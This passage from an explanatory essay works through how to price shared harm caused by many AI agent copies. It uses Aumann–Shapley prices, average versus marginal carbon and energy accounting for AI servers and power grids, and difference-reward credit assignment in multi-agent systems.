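The price becomes more useful when the copies differ. Suppose each of the 800 light copies puts 1 unit of load on the website, each of the 200 heavy copies puts 4 units on it, and the harm is q²/1,000 dollars for a total load of q. The load is 800 + 4 × 200 = 1,600 units, and the harm is 1,600²/1,000 = $2,560. When a fraction t of each type is present, the load is 1,600t, and one more unit costs 2 × 1,600t/1,000 = 3.2t dollars. The prices are therefore

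light: ∫₀¹ 3.2t dt = $1.60

heavy: ∫₀¹ 4 × 3.2t dt = $6.40

Each type pays $1,280 in total. An equal share would charge every copy $2.56, so the light copies would pay for much of the heavy copies' load. Leave-one-out charges would be about $3.20 for a light copy and $12.78 for a heavy one, and would collect $5,116, almost twice the harm.

In a second case, the two types affect each other. Suppose 800 copies search the website and 200 copies edit its pages. Edits do no harm by themselves, but each one makes the searches more expensive, because the server has to update its index. With x search copies and y edit copies, the harm is x²/1,000 + xy/500 dollars, which comes to $640 + $320 = $960. When a fraction t of each type is present, the marginal harm is 2(800t)/1,000 + 200t/500 = 2t dollars for a search copy and 800t/500 = 1.6t dollars for an edit copy, so the prices are

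search: ∫₀¹ 2t dt = $1.00

edit: ∫₀¹ 1.6t dt = $0.80

The search copies pay $800 and the edit copies pay $160. The search copies pay all of the $640 that the searches cost on their own, and the two types split the $320 from their interaction equally.

### Telephone bills at Cornell

In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) used this method to set rates for telephone service that an organisation buys in bulk for many small users. The rates have to be fair and cover all the costs. Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone billing, according to Samet and Tauman (1982) in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*.

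When an organisation buys telephone calls in bulk, charging callers the marginal cost of a call may not cover the price of the contract. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* (Mirman, Samet and Tauman, 1983) shows how Aumann–Shapley prices deal with this, using an example with two unnamed goods that could be two kinds of call. Without a contract, the calls cost $3 and $2 an hour. With a contract, the organisation pays $9 and then $1 an hour for either kind. Its users make six hours of each, so it takes the contract and pays $21. Charging them the marginal cost of $1 an hour would collect only $12.

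If both kinds of call grow in proportion, the contract becomes cheaper halfway along the path. The marginal costs are $3 and $2 an hour over the first half, and both are $1 over the second. The prices are the averages, $2 and $1.50, so six hours of each kind cost $21 in total. The volunteers could divide the cost of a new server in the same way if they would buy it only once traffic made it worthwhile.

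The method treats each tiny unit of service, rather than each user, as a contributor. Leonard Mirman, Yair Tauman and Israel Zang explain in a chapter of Young's *Cost Allocation* (1985) that if the users were the contributors, the price of a call could change when users swapped calls among themselves, even though the total number of calls and total cost stayed the same.

The same problem arises with the three operators who run 500, 300 and 200 copies. With operators as the contributors, the Shapley value charged the largest, A, $667 of the $1,000 outage. If A splits into two companies with 250 copies each, any two of the four companies can cause the outage but none can alone, so the second to arrive always pays. Each company pays $250 on average, and A's total bill falls to $500. With copies as the contributors, each copy pays $1, so A pays $500 whether it splits or not. *Aumann-Shapley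 Pricing*, which treats each indivisible unit as a separate contributor, shows more generally that nobody gains by splitting or merging their demands.

Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) proposed Aumann–Shapley prices for dividing the cost of a transport network among the destinations it serves. Banez-Chicharro, Olmos and colleagues (2017), in *Beneficiaries of transmission expansion projects of an expansion plan*, used an Aumann–Shapley approach to work out who benefits from new electricity lines. Like the copies, lines can be redundant, because the value of one depends on which others the plan includes. In another chapter of *Cost Allocation*, however, Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg concluded that game-theoretic and other proposals had so far had little effect on how firms divided their common costs.

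### The conditions behind the prices

Samet and Tauman proved that, when harm changes smoothly with the number of copies and starts at zero, only Aumann–Shapley prices meet these five conditions:

- The charges add up to the total harm.
- The unit of measurement makes no difference, so the price of a thousand requests is a thousand times the price of one.
- Types that affect the harm in the same way pay the same price, as red and blue cars should if they cost the same to make.
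- If the harm is the sum of two separate harms, the price is the sum of the two prices.
- If extra copies never reduce the harm, no price is negative.

Without the first condition, many other prices are possible, each a weighted average of marginal harm along the path of proportional growth. Aumann–Shapley prices weight every point on the path equally, while marginal-cost prices put all the weight on the end point, where every copy is present. For the light copies, equal weights give $1.60 and the end point gives $3.20. Samet and Tauman also showed that strengthening the last condition leads to marginal-cost prices, up to a constant multiple. The stronger version requires a price of at least zero whenever extra copies do not reduce the harm near the actual numbers, even if they reduce it at much smaller numbers.

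A light copy with an errand worth $2 would therefore go ahead under the Aumann–Shapley price, although its requests add about $3.20 of harm. The gap between the two prices can be much wider near a capacity limit. In the simple queue described earlier, with a limit of 400 requests a second and 380 arriving, a request waits 50 milliseconds on average. One more request adds one second of waiting, nearly all of it for other users. If all requests are alike, the Aumann–Shapley price covers only the 50 milliseconds. McLean and Sharkey, in *Alternative Methods for Cost Allocation in Stochastic Service Systems*, recommend both Aumann–Shapley prices and the finite Shapley value for setting fees on a shared resource with a queue, such as a computer centre.

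The prices do give a developer a reason to make its agents more efficient. Young showed that these are the only prices that meet conditions like his three for the Shapley value. One condition is that a type's price never rises when its marginal harm has fallen at every level of activity. For example, if the developer cuts the load of the heavy copies from 4 units to 2, their price falls from $6.40 to $2.40. The light copies' price also falls, from $1.60 to $1.20, because the website is less busy.

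Young compared these prices with Ramsey prices, which cover the bill by adding the largest percentage mark-ups to services whose users are least likely to give them up. Ramsey prices deter fewer worthwhile errands, but the users who most need the website pay the most. They also require estimates of how each group would respond to a higher price, while Aumann–Shapley prices require only the harm and the number of copies.

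### How close the prices come to the finite Shapley value

In both two-type cases above, the prices exactly equal the finite Shapley value. When harm is a sum of squares and products of two quantities, it consists of contributions from single copies and pairs of copies, and the Shapley value splits each pair's contribution equally.

With other curves, the two differ, but only very slightly if there are many copies. Suppose the harm from the 800 light and 200 heavy copies is q³/1,600,000, which also comes to $2,560. The Aumann–Shapley prices are still $1.60 and $6.40. Averaging over all the orders gives about $1.601 and $6.397.

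The approximation gets worse when one contributor is a large part of the total. Suppose four light copies each add 1 unit of load, one heavy copy adds 4, and a total load of q causes q³ dollars of harm, here $512. The Aumann–Shapley prices are $64 for each light copy and $256 for the heavy one, while the Shapley values are $70 and $232. They differ because Aumann–Shapley pricing assumes that all loads grow gradually in proportion, but the heavy copy's load arrives all at once. A designer with a few large contributors and thousands of small ones could treat the large ones individually and only the small ones as a continuum.

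### Jumps and fixed costs

The formula averages marginal harm, so it fails if the harm jumps. On the threshold curve, the marginal harm is zero except at the 400th unit of load, where it is undefined, and averaging the zeros would charge nobody for the outage. A designer can replace the jump with a steep rise over a few units. If the total load is 1,600 units, each unit then costs $1,000/1,600, so a light copy pays about $0.63 and a heavy copy $2.50.

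A fixed cost is a jump at the start, and Mirman and colleagues showed that the five conditions then contradict each other. Suppose two types each have one copy, each copy adds $1 of harm, and there is a fixed cost of C. The copies affect the harm identically, so they should pay the same. But the total can also be split into $1 for the first copy and $1 + C for the second. Adding the prices for the two parts then makes the second copy pay the whole fixed cost.

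They kept the requirement of equal prices and relaxed the one about adding. Their version requires only that some way of splitting the fixed cost between the separate harms makes the prices add up. Each type's share of the fixed cost is then proportional to what it already pays. Suppose the volunteers also need a $400 filter as soon as any copy visits. With the 800 light and 200 heavy copies, the price rises from $1.60 to $1.85 for a light copy and from $6.40 to $7.40 for a heavy one. The finite Shapley value instead divides the filter's cost equally, at $0.40 per copy, which gives $2.00 and $6.80.

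### Growing every type in proportion

Real populations rarely grow in fixed proportions. The table shows how the search and edit copies would split the $960 of harm they cause if each copy paid for the harm it added as the population grew along a different path.

| Path of growth | Charge per search copy | Charge per edit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Search copies first, then edit copies | $0.80 | $1.60 |
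| Edit copies first, then search copies | $1.20 | $0 |
| Both in proportion | $1.00 | $0.80 |

*Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) describes an alternative, the Shapley–Shubik rule, which averages over paths that add all the copies of one type before any of the next. Here the averages equal the Aumann–Shapley prices of $1.00 and $0.80, but the two rules can differ. If the harm were x²y/128,000, for a total of $1,000, the Shapley–Shubik rule would charge each type $500 in total, while Aumann–Shapley prices would charge the search copies $667 and the edit copies $333.

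Proportional growth can also make the charges unstable. Suppose an outage costing $1,000 requires at least 400 searches and at least 50 edits, and each copy makes one search or one edit. With 800 search copies and 200 edit copies, there are enough edits after a quarter of the growth and enough searches after half. Because the searches reach their threshold last, each search copy pays $1.25 and the edit copies pay nothing. With only 80 edit copies, the edits would reach their threshold last, so each edit copy would pay $12.50 and the search copies would pay nothing for the same outage. The finite Shapley value would change almost as abruptly.

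The price also depends on where the path starts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers use the same formula, called Integrated Gradients, to explain a model's output in terms of its inputs, and that they have to choose a starting point. For the website, the designer has to decide whether the starting point includes human visitors. Suppose people add 400 units of load to the copies' 1,600, so that the harm is 2,000²/1,000 = $4,000. If the path starts with the people already there, the copies pay $2.40 per unit. If people and copies grow together from zero, everyone's price is $2.00 per unit. The first choice charges the copies for all the extra harm that results from copies and people using the website together, and the second charges them for half of it.

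## Average and marginal footprints in energy and carbon accounts

Carbon accountants also have to choose between average and marginal charges, because a power grid's customers cause its emissions together. An attributional account divides existing emissions among users, as the average charge does with the harm from the website outage. A consequential account estimates how a decision changes emissions by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise, as the leave-one-out charge does.

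The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol writes some of the most widely used rules for company emissions reports. Its *Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts* (2025) distinguishes attributional accounts, which answer questions such as how much of last year's emissions a company should report, from consequential accounts, which help a company decide what to do next. Suppose a factory is considering rooftop solar panels. It would buy less electricity from the grid, so its reported emissions would fall. But if the region already has plenty of solar power, the new panels may mostly displace electricity from existing ones, and total emissions would hardly change. The same panels would cut emissions more in Georgia or Poland, where fossil fuels supply much more of the power.

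### The biofuel dispute

Biofuel policy mixed up these two questions. European governments planned to reward fuels according to how much less they emitted over their life cycle than fossil fuel. A life-cycle assessment adds up the emissions from all of a product's stages, which for a biofuel run from the fertiliser to the engine. Ecometrica's *Consequential and Attributional Approaches to LCA* (2008), a guide for policy makers, warned that biofuel reports tended not to distinguish the two kinds of assessment, so people could pick the wrong method, combine both in one assessment or misread the result.

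Suppose that making and burning a litre of biofuel emits 2 kg of carbon dioxide and a litre of petrol emits 3 kg. An attributional comparison gives a saving of one third. But if the extra fuel lowers prices and people drive more, each litre of biofuel might replace only 0.6 litres of petrol. Each litre of biofuel would then raise emissions by 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2 kg, so a policy expected to cut them by a third would increase them. Growing the crop may add more emissions if farmers elsewhere clear forest to replace the food that the land used to produce.

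*Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits* (Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig, 2013) argued that the attributional method is too simplified to predict what will happen to the climate, although analysts often presented its results as if switching fuels would cut emissions by the stated percentage. The effect on emissions depends heavily on what the new fuel replaces. *The Climate Impacts of Bioenergy Systems Depend on Market and Regulatory Policy* (2010) had already found that electricity from biomass could reduce emissions if it displaced coal power and increase them if it displaced wind power.

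IS4IE's *Life Cycle Assessment Misleads Policy Makers* records three published replies to the paper and a response from Plevin and his co-authors. One difficulty for their side is that a consequential estimate depends on a model of what farmers and drivers would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Another is deciding how far to trace a fuel's effects. According to Advanced Biofuels USA's *2 Studies Target Sticking Points, Gaps in Life-Cycle Calculations of Biofuels*, Geoff Cooper of the Renewable Fuels Association, an American ethanol group, argued that anyone who counts biofuels' effects on land use must look just as hard at the indirect effects of other fuels. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but counting every consequence of one fuel and only the supply chain of the other does mix the two methods.

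The same mistake is easy to make with AI copies. On the website's saturating curve, the last of 1,000 copies adds about $0.145 of harm, while the average is $1. A designer who compared a copy's marginal harm with a human visitor's average harm would conclude that the copy was about one-seventh as harmful, even if their requests were identical.

Brandão, Azzi and colleagues (2021) stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *The modelling approach determines the carbon footprint of biofuels*. The National Academies, which advise the United States government, concluded that no single method can answer every question about a fuel's climate impact and that average and marginal methods both have important roles.

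### One server, two footprints

The two accounts can differ greatly for a single AI server. Suppose a server draws 600 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at its limit of 10,000 prompts an hour, with power rising linearly in between. At n prompts an hour, it draws 600 + 0.04n watts.

| Prompts per hour | Power | Average energy per prompt | Running energy of one more prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 640 W | 0.64 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
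| 5,000 | 800 W | 0.16 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| 10,000 | 1,000 W | 0.10 Wh | 0.04 Wh |

The average footprint per prompt falls as the server gets busier because more prompts share the same 600 watts. An operator can therefore report a falling average while its total electricity use rises.

If each of the 1,000 copies of the web agent sends one prompt an hour to this server, leave-one-out charges of 0.04 Wh per copy account for only 40 of the 640 Wh used. The other 600 Wh don't depend on any single copy, but if none of the copies sent prompts, the operator could switch the server off and save all 640 Wh.

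The 0.04 Wh also leaves out the next server. The 10,001st prompt in an hour makes the operator switch on another machine, which draws 600 watts before it answers anything. If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that requires it, a small chance of a large step of the kind Kagan described, the expected cost is

0.04 + 600/10,000 = 0.10 Wh

This equals the average at full load. The 1 in 10,000 chance is reasonable for an operator that fills thousands of servers and adds one whenever the rest are full. It is wrong for a lone server handling 1,000 prompts an hour, where the limit is 9,000 prompts away and one more prompt adds about 0.04 Wh. If the operator adds a server for every 5,000 prompts an hour to keep spare capacity, the expected energy per extra prompt is 0.04 + 600/5,000 = 0.16 Wh, which is again the average for a server at that load.

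### What companies publish

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy used by the servers that answer prompts in Google's Gemini apps. They put the median text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the host computers' processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle spare machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. When they counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. They left out training, external networks and users' own devices.

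Elsworth and colleagues compared this estimate with others, including a figure from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, calculations by Alex de Vries and the research institute Epoch AI, and measurements of the open model BLOOM by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues.

| Figure | Energy per prompt | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, chips only | 0.10 Wh | AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres |
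| Gemini, full system | 0.24 Wh | chips, host computers, idle machines and overhead |
| ChatGPT, Altman, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | not explained |
| ChatGPT, Epoch AI, 2025 | about 0.3 Wh | an estimate from assumed hardware and model size |
| GPT-3.5, De Vries, 2023 | about 3 Wh | an estimate from hardware specifications and assumed usage |
| BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022 | 4 Wh | chips and host computers, answering one prompt at a time |

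Energy estimates for the same model can vary with the method of measurement. Two published measurements of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, came to about 1.7 Wh and 0.3 Wh per prompt. Estimates also go out of date quickly. Google's energy use per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which lowers the average as in the server example.

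Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median prompt is one model's average energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues divided each model's total energy by its number of prompts, ranked the models by the result and reported the figure for the model that served the median prompt. They chose the median because a small number of prompts, served by little-used models or containing a lot of text, use far more energy than the rest. An agent that works through long documents may send such prompts.

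Subtracting the 0.02 Wh for idle machines does not give the marginal figure either. Part of the power a machine draws while answering prompts is power it would have drawn while idle, and the published breakdown counts that part as active use.

The carbon figure also uses averages. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy by 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, Google's average for 2024 after subtracting the clean electricity it had bought under contract. This gives 0.023 grams, and manufacturing the hardware adds 0.010, for a total of about 0.03. Without counting those contracts, Google's average was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the 0.023 grams to 0.083. Neither number measures how much a power station's emissions rise when someone sends a prompt.

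The French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer from its assistant, or 38 times Google's total. Elsworth and colleagues describe Mistral's figure as a "marginal impact", which probably means the impact of answering a prompt, excluding any share of training. The phrase alone doesn't show that Mistral used a marginal emission rate for its electricity.

### Which power station responds

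Power stations have to match demand at every moment. When a data centre starts a large job, the grid operator raises output at plants with spare capacity, usually the cheapest. These are the marginal plants, and they change with the hour and the season. *CATS* (2026), a simulator for scheduling AI jobs, uses the marginal emission rate, which is the carbon dioxide caused by one more unit of demand. The average rate is total emissions divided by total generation, including output from nuclear and solar plants that would have run anyway.

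Moving electricity demand to a region with lower average emissions can raise total emissions. Suppose one region gets 90% of its power from nuclear plants and 10% from coal, and coal plants meet any extra demand. Another region runs entirely on efficient gas plants. If coal emits 0.90 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas emits 0.38, the regional averages are 0.09 and 0.38. Using these averages, an operator that moves 80 megawatts of computing from the gas region to the nuclear one for an hour would report a saving of about 23 tonnes. Emissions would rise by 80 × (0.90 − 0.38), or about 42 tonnes. *The Environmental Potential of Hyper-Scale Data Centers* (2020) found the same effect in a grid simulation, where moving 80 megawatts toward regions with lower average emissions increased the total.

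Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, estimated the difference between average and marginal emission rates for PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, whose territory includes the world's biggest concentration of data centres. They modelled which of 682 fossil-fuel units would respond to extra demand in each hour of 2025. In January the average rate was 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but the marginal rate for an extra 100 megawatts was 0.65. A data centre that drew this extra power all month would cause 48,250 tonnes of emissions but report only 25,780 under the usual average method. The other 47% would raise the region's average, so other customers would report it as theirs. In April the share reported by others reached 59%.

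Charging everyone the marginal rate errs in the opposite direction and can overcount emissions. If all of PJM's customers had reported 0.65 tonnes per megawatt-hour in January, their reports would have added up to almost twice the region's emissions. Shi and Yan cite a test in which marginal rates used for accounting assigned more than twice what the system emitted. But in the same test, scheduling by marginal rates was the only strategy that reduced emissions. *CATS* uses marginal rates for both accounting and scheduling. That is sensible for comparing two schedules for one operator, but if every operator reported the resulting footprints, they would not add up to total emissions.

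A marginal rate is also inaccurate for large changes. At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, the marginal plant in the model was a coal unit that emitted 0.96 tonnes per megawatt-hour and had only 47.5 megawatts to spare. A 100-megawatt increase would have drawn the other 52.5 megawatts from a gas unit that emitted 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The increase would therefore have caused 0.66 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which a marginal rate of the kind usually published would have overstated by 45%. A 100-megawatt cut in the same hour would have avoided the full 0.96 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Plants are ordered by price, so the next one may be dirtier or cleaner, and the damage from each additional megawatt-hour can rise or fall as demand grows.

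In every month except July, the marginal rate for a 1,000-megawatt increase was off by more than 10% in 60% to 83% of hours. The effects of increases and cuts nearly agreed when averaged over a month, but a data centre that schedules its work hour by hour can't rely on the errors cancelling.

A study of the German grid that Shi and Yan cite found that a marginal rate usually stays exact for changes of up to about 5 megawatts. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, that is about 20 million prompts an hour. The marginal rate can therefore be used to estimate the effect of removing one copy, but removing a whole data centre requires a calculation like Shi and Yan's.

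The model leaves out transmission limits, and it put coal at the margin in 45% to 49% of hours in January and July, compared with 21% to 28% in PJM's data for a site in Virginia. The model therefore probably overstates the emissions that extra demand causes and the share that other customers report. The average emissions rate would still be too low for a scheduling decision, because nuclear and renewable plants rarely respond to extra demand.

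### Short-run and long-run rates for a new data centre

All these rates take the existing power stations as given. They are short-run rates, which accountants call the operating margin, and they suit decisions such as whether to run a job at noon or at midnight. A new data centre may draw power for decades. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes how steady growth in demand can affect which plants companies build, where they add power lines and when they close old plants. A long-run rate includes these changes. The part that comes from building or closing power stations is the build margin.

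Short-run and long-run marginal emissions can differ widely. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts all year, or 876,000 megawatt-hours. At Shi and Yan's January rate of 0.65 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its short-run emissions are about 570,000 tonnes a year. If the local utility responds by building wind farms for half of the demand and efficient gas plants for the other half, the long-run rate is 0.19 and emissions are about 170,000 tonnes. If it keeps open a coal plant that would otherwise have closed, the rate is 0.90 and emissions are about 790,000 tonnes. Using PJM's January average rate gives about 310,000 tonnes in all three cases.

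Accountants can combine the two margins:

combined rate = w × operating margin + (1 − w) × build margin

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w at one half, the wind-and-gas case gives 0.42 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The weight matters as much as the measurements, and the right one depends on how long the new demand will last and how far ahead the utility knew about it.

The server example also has a short-run and a long-run figure. The short-run figure is the running energy of 0.04 Wh, and the long-run figure is 0.10 Wh because it includes the chance that the operator needs another server. If extra prompts also lead the operator to buy that server, the long-run figure should include the energy used to make it.

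Many published studies of AI's footprint still use averages. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses annual averages for demand and emissions, but recommends consequential methods for deciding when or where to operate a new data centre.

### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's revision

Under the GHG Protocol's 2015 rules on purchased electricity (scope 2), companies report two attributional figures, meaning figures that assign them a share of existing emissions. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates. The market-based figure reflects the electricity the company has contracted to buy, which is why Google could report emissions of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 345.

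In October 2025 the organisation proposed stricter rules for the market-based figure. Large companies would have to match their clean-energy purchases to their consumption hour by hour, and buy from sources that could plausibly deliver the power to them. Current rules let companies match over a whole year, so certificates from solar panels in July can cover a data centre's consumption on a December night. The proposal exempted smaller companies and included a clause protecting existing contracts.

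The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for hourly matching as proposed, especially from companies and industry groups. Supporters thought it would tie reports more closely to when and where companies use electricity and direct money to new clean power. Opponents thought the market-based figure should record what companies buy, with no need for a physical link, and feared that costly rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all.

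Google argued for closer matching by time and place, according to pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026). Schneider Electric, which advises companies on energy purchases, opposed making it compulsory. Its representative Mike Nolan said that hourly tracking is not yet possible across the United States or worldwide, and that most of the company's clients lack the energy teams that large technology companies have. *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol* reports that Apple and Amazon joined Schneider in a letter with a similar warning.

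Hourly matching would make attributional reports more precise, but they still would not estimate impact. A data centre could match every hour of its consumption with power from an old hydroelectric dam that would have produced the same amount without the contract. Some respondents therefore wanted to limit companies' clean electricity claims to newer projects.

The GHG Protocol consulted separately on consequential methods, and its *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarises the 185 responses. Supporters said these methods direct investment to where it reduces emissions most and can recognise batteries, which an attributional report shows only as extra consumption. ACORE's *GHG Protocol Electricity-Sector Consequential Methods Public Consultation Response* (2026) also supported developing them. But of the 133 respondents who judged the proposed formula, which multiplies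 electricity by marginal emission rates, 63% thought it inappropriate.

Many of these critics objected to the hourly data it would require. Others objected that it counted the emissions a project avoids but not those a company's consumption causes, although the expert group's full proposal had subtracted one from the other. Respondents also worried about double counting, since a utility, a buyer and a battery owner could each claim the same avoided tonne. Parfit could accept overlapping credits for his rescuers, but credits that companies publish or sell have to sum to the total avoided.

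The choice of baseline also caused problems. If a company recalculates it every year, a project that helps clean up the grid will seem to achieve less and less, because the grid is assumed to get cleaner without the project too. Several respondents suggested setting the baseline when the project begins and keeping it unchanged.

There was also a dispute over which proposals went to public consultation. Responding to a complaint about a proposal called the Marginal Impact Method, GHG Protocol (2025) denied that an earlier blog post had endorsed the method or implied that it would go to consultation. The organisation also promised that no new scope 2 requirements would take effect before its work on reporting the impacts of actions had produced results.

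In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its experts to develop several market-based approaches instead of one, and the organisation announced that it would merge its corporate rules with those of ISO, the international standards body. GHG Protocol had expected to publish the electricity rules in 2027. It now plans a joint consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Until then the 2015 guidance remains the published version.

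The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, Trellis reported. But its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026).

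The GHG Protocol currently plans to have companies publish separate statements of their physical emissions, their market-based emissions and the effects of their actions. It advises companies that want to start now not to subtract one statement from another. A data-centre operator could then report its share of the grid's emissions and, separately, the emissions its latest expansion added, without using a wind farm it had financed elsewhere to reduce either number.

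## Building the charge into an agent's objective

A charge inside an AI agent's objective has to change what the agent does, whereas a carbon account gives managers a number and leaves the decision to them. The designer therefore needs to know how each copy would respond to the charge. In the formula U = u − μR, the charge replaces R. Researchers who train teams of robots call this kind of problem credit assignment, which means turning one result for the whole team into a separate score for each member.

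### Difference rewards

A difference reward scores an agent by the team's result minus the result the team would have had without it:

reward for agent i = G(whole team) − G(team without i)

Here G is the result for the whole team. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* proposed an early version, called "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed. In practice, the designer usually replaces the agent's action with one that has no effect.

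Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, explain why this works well in many teams. The subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does, so anything that raises the agent's score raises the team's result by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents.

For the website, let G be the total value of the errands minus the harm, and let each errand be worth $0.50. When all 1,000 copies act, G is $500 − $1,000 = −$500. If one copy does not act, G is $499.50 − $1,000 = −$500.50. The difference reward is therefore +$0.50 for each copy, although the team has lost $500. Scoring every copy by the team's full result would not help, because that result falls by $0.50 when one copy does not act.

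A redundant agent's contribution is zero, which is what the designer wants in other tasks. Dixit and colleagues describe rovers that explore points of interest on Mars, where only the closest observation of each point counts. A second rover at the same point gets no reward, so it learns to go somewhere else. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) still uses this idea to stop agents exploring the same ground twice.

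### Adding imaginary copies with D++

Difference rewards also give an agent little to learn from when a task needs several agents at once. *The Power of Suggestion*, by Zerbel and Tumer, gives the example of a table that takes three agents to lift. An agent that tries to lift it alone gets no reward, even though lifting is the right action, so it may never learn to try again.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, dealt with this by asking what would happen if more agents like this one were present. The agent's score is

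D++ = [G(team plus n extra copies of the agent) − G(team)] / n

In the table example, two imaginary partners are enough to lift the table, so the agent gets half the value of a lifted table for trying. Setting n, the number of imaginary partners, to −1 gives the ordinary difference reward. The algorithm compares that reward with the score the agent would get with extra partners. If extra partners would help, it adds them one at a time until the score rises. In simulations with 12 robots and 10 points of interest, each of which needed three or six observers at the same time, robots rewarded with D++ did better than robots rewarded with the team's result or the difference reward.

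Asking the same question can reveal a harm before it happens. Suppose 300 copies are using the website, so the leave-one-out and add-one-in charges are both $0. If 100 more copies like this one joined, the website would go down, and D++ would charge the copy $1,000/100 = $10. But D++ keeps the higher of its scores, which makes sense for rewards. Here the higher score is $0, so the copy wouldn't be charged. To use D++ for harms, a designer would have to change it to keep the lower score.

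The other limitation is harder to fix. Zerbel and Tumer point out that D++ gives no guidance once enough agents have already coordinated. With 1,000 copies acting, more copies would do no further damage, so the charge is $0 again. If the designer removed 601 copies instead of adding some, the formula would give $1,000/601 = $1.66, which is the charge based on the degree of responsibility. But the published algorithm never removes more than one agent.

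Designers must also choose which imaginary partners to add. Identical partners are reasonable for copies of one model. For teams of different robots, Dixit and colleagues had each agent learn which types of partner were useful, and this beat picking types at random by more than 40%. Zerbel and Tumer had an outside supervisor suggest the partners, so that an agent would not pursue a task that needed five more agents when another needed only two. For the website, a supervisor with a record that 1,000 copies are running could tell each one how many partners to assume.

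### Which numbers of copies are stable

A number of acting copies is stable if no copy could raise its own score by changing its decision while the others keep theirs. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The table shows the stable numbers for the threshold curve, where the outage happens if 400 or more copies act.

| Value of each errand | Charge | What a copy pays when all 1,000 act | Stable numbers |
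|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Leave-one-out | $0 | 399 and 1,000 |
| $0.50 | Average | $1 | 399 only |
| $1.50 | Leave-one-out | $0 | 399 and 1,000 |
| $1.50 | Average | $1 | 399 and 1,000 |

If each errand is worth $0.50, the best outcome is for 399 copies to act, which gains $199.50. Under the leave-one-out charge this is stable, because a 400th copy would pay $1,000. But if all 1,000 copies are acting, each pays nothing and has no reason to stop, so that outcome is stable too, at a net loss of $500. To reach the best outcome from there, 601 copies would have to stop together.

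The average charge prevents the bad outcome. When all 1,000 copies run the errand, each pays $1 for something worth $0.50, so copies drop out. The charge rises as they leave because fewer copies split the same total, which gives the rest more reason to drop out. This continues until 399 are left and the charge falls to zero. A 400th copy would pay $2.50, so it doesn't join.

With errands worth $1.50, the average charge no longer does this. Each copy pays $1 and keeps $0.50, so all 1,000 go on acting, for a net gain of $500. If only 399 acted, the gain would be $598.50. The outcome depends on how many copies are acting at first. If 667 or more are acting, the charge is below $1.50 and the others join them. If 665 or fewer are acting and the site is down, copies leave until 399 remain.

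The average charge fails in this way whenever errands are worth between $1 and about $1.66. Above $1.66, having all 1,000 copies run errands and cause an outage is worth more than having 399 run errands without one. The charge based on the degree of responsibility has the correct cutoff of $1.66, but the copies' charges add up to more than the harm, so a designer who uses it to steer the copies can't also use it to bill the volunteers.

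### Deciding who the 399 are

Even when 399 is the only stable number, the charge doesn't determine which copies go ahead. Copies with the same weights, instructions and information will tend to reach the same decision, so something must distinguish them. Each copy could have a serial number, with only numbers 1 to 399 allowed to send requests. The copies could share a counter or a lottery, a scheduler could hand out 399 permits, or copies that can communicate could agree on a joint budget. All of these methods need a reliable figure for the website's limit. If some errands are worth more than others, the permits should go to those first.

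Without any of this, the copies can only choose at random. Suppose each copy goes ahead with the same probability and pays the average charge. The probability settles at about 38.6%, where the expected charge equals the $0.50 that the errand is worth. The website then goes down about one time in five. Each copy breaks even on average and the charges add up to the harm, so the expected net gain from all the errands is zero.

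A designer can do much better by setting the probability directly. If every copy goes ahead with probability 35.6%, about 356 act, the website fails about twice in 1,000 occasions, and the expected gain is about $176. That is close to the $199.50 that perfect coordination would bring, and the copies don't have to exchange messages.

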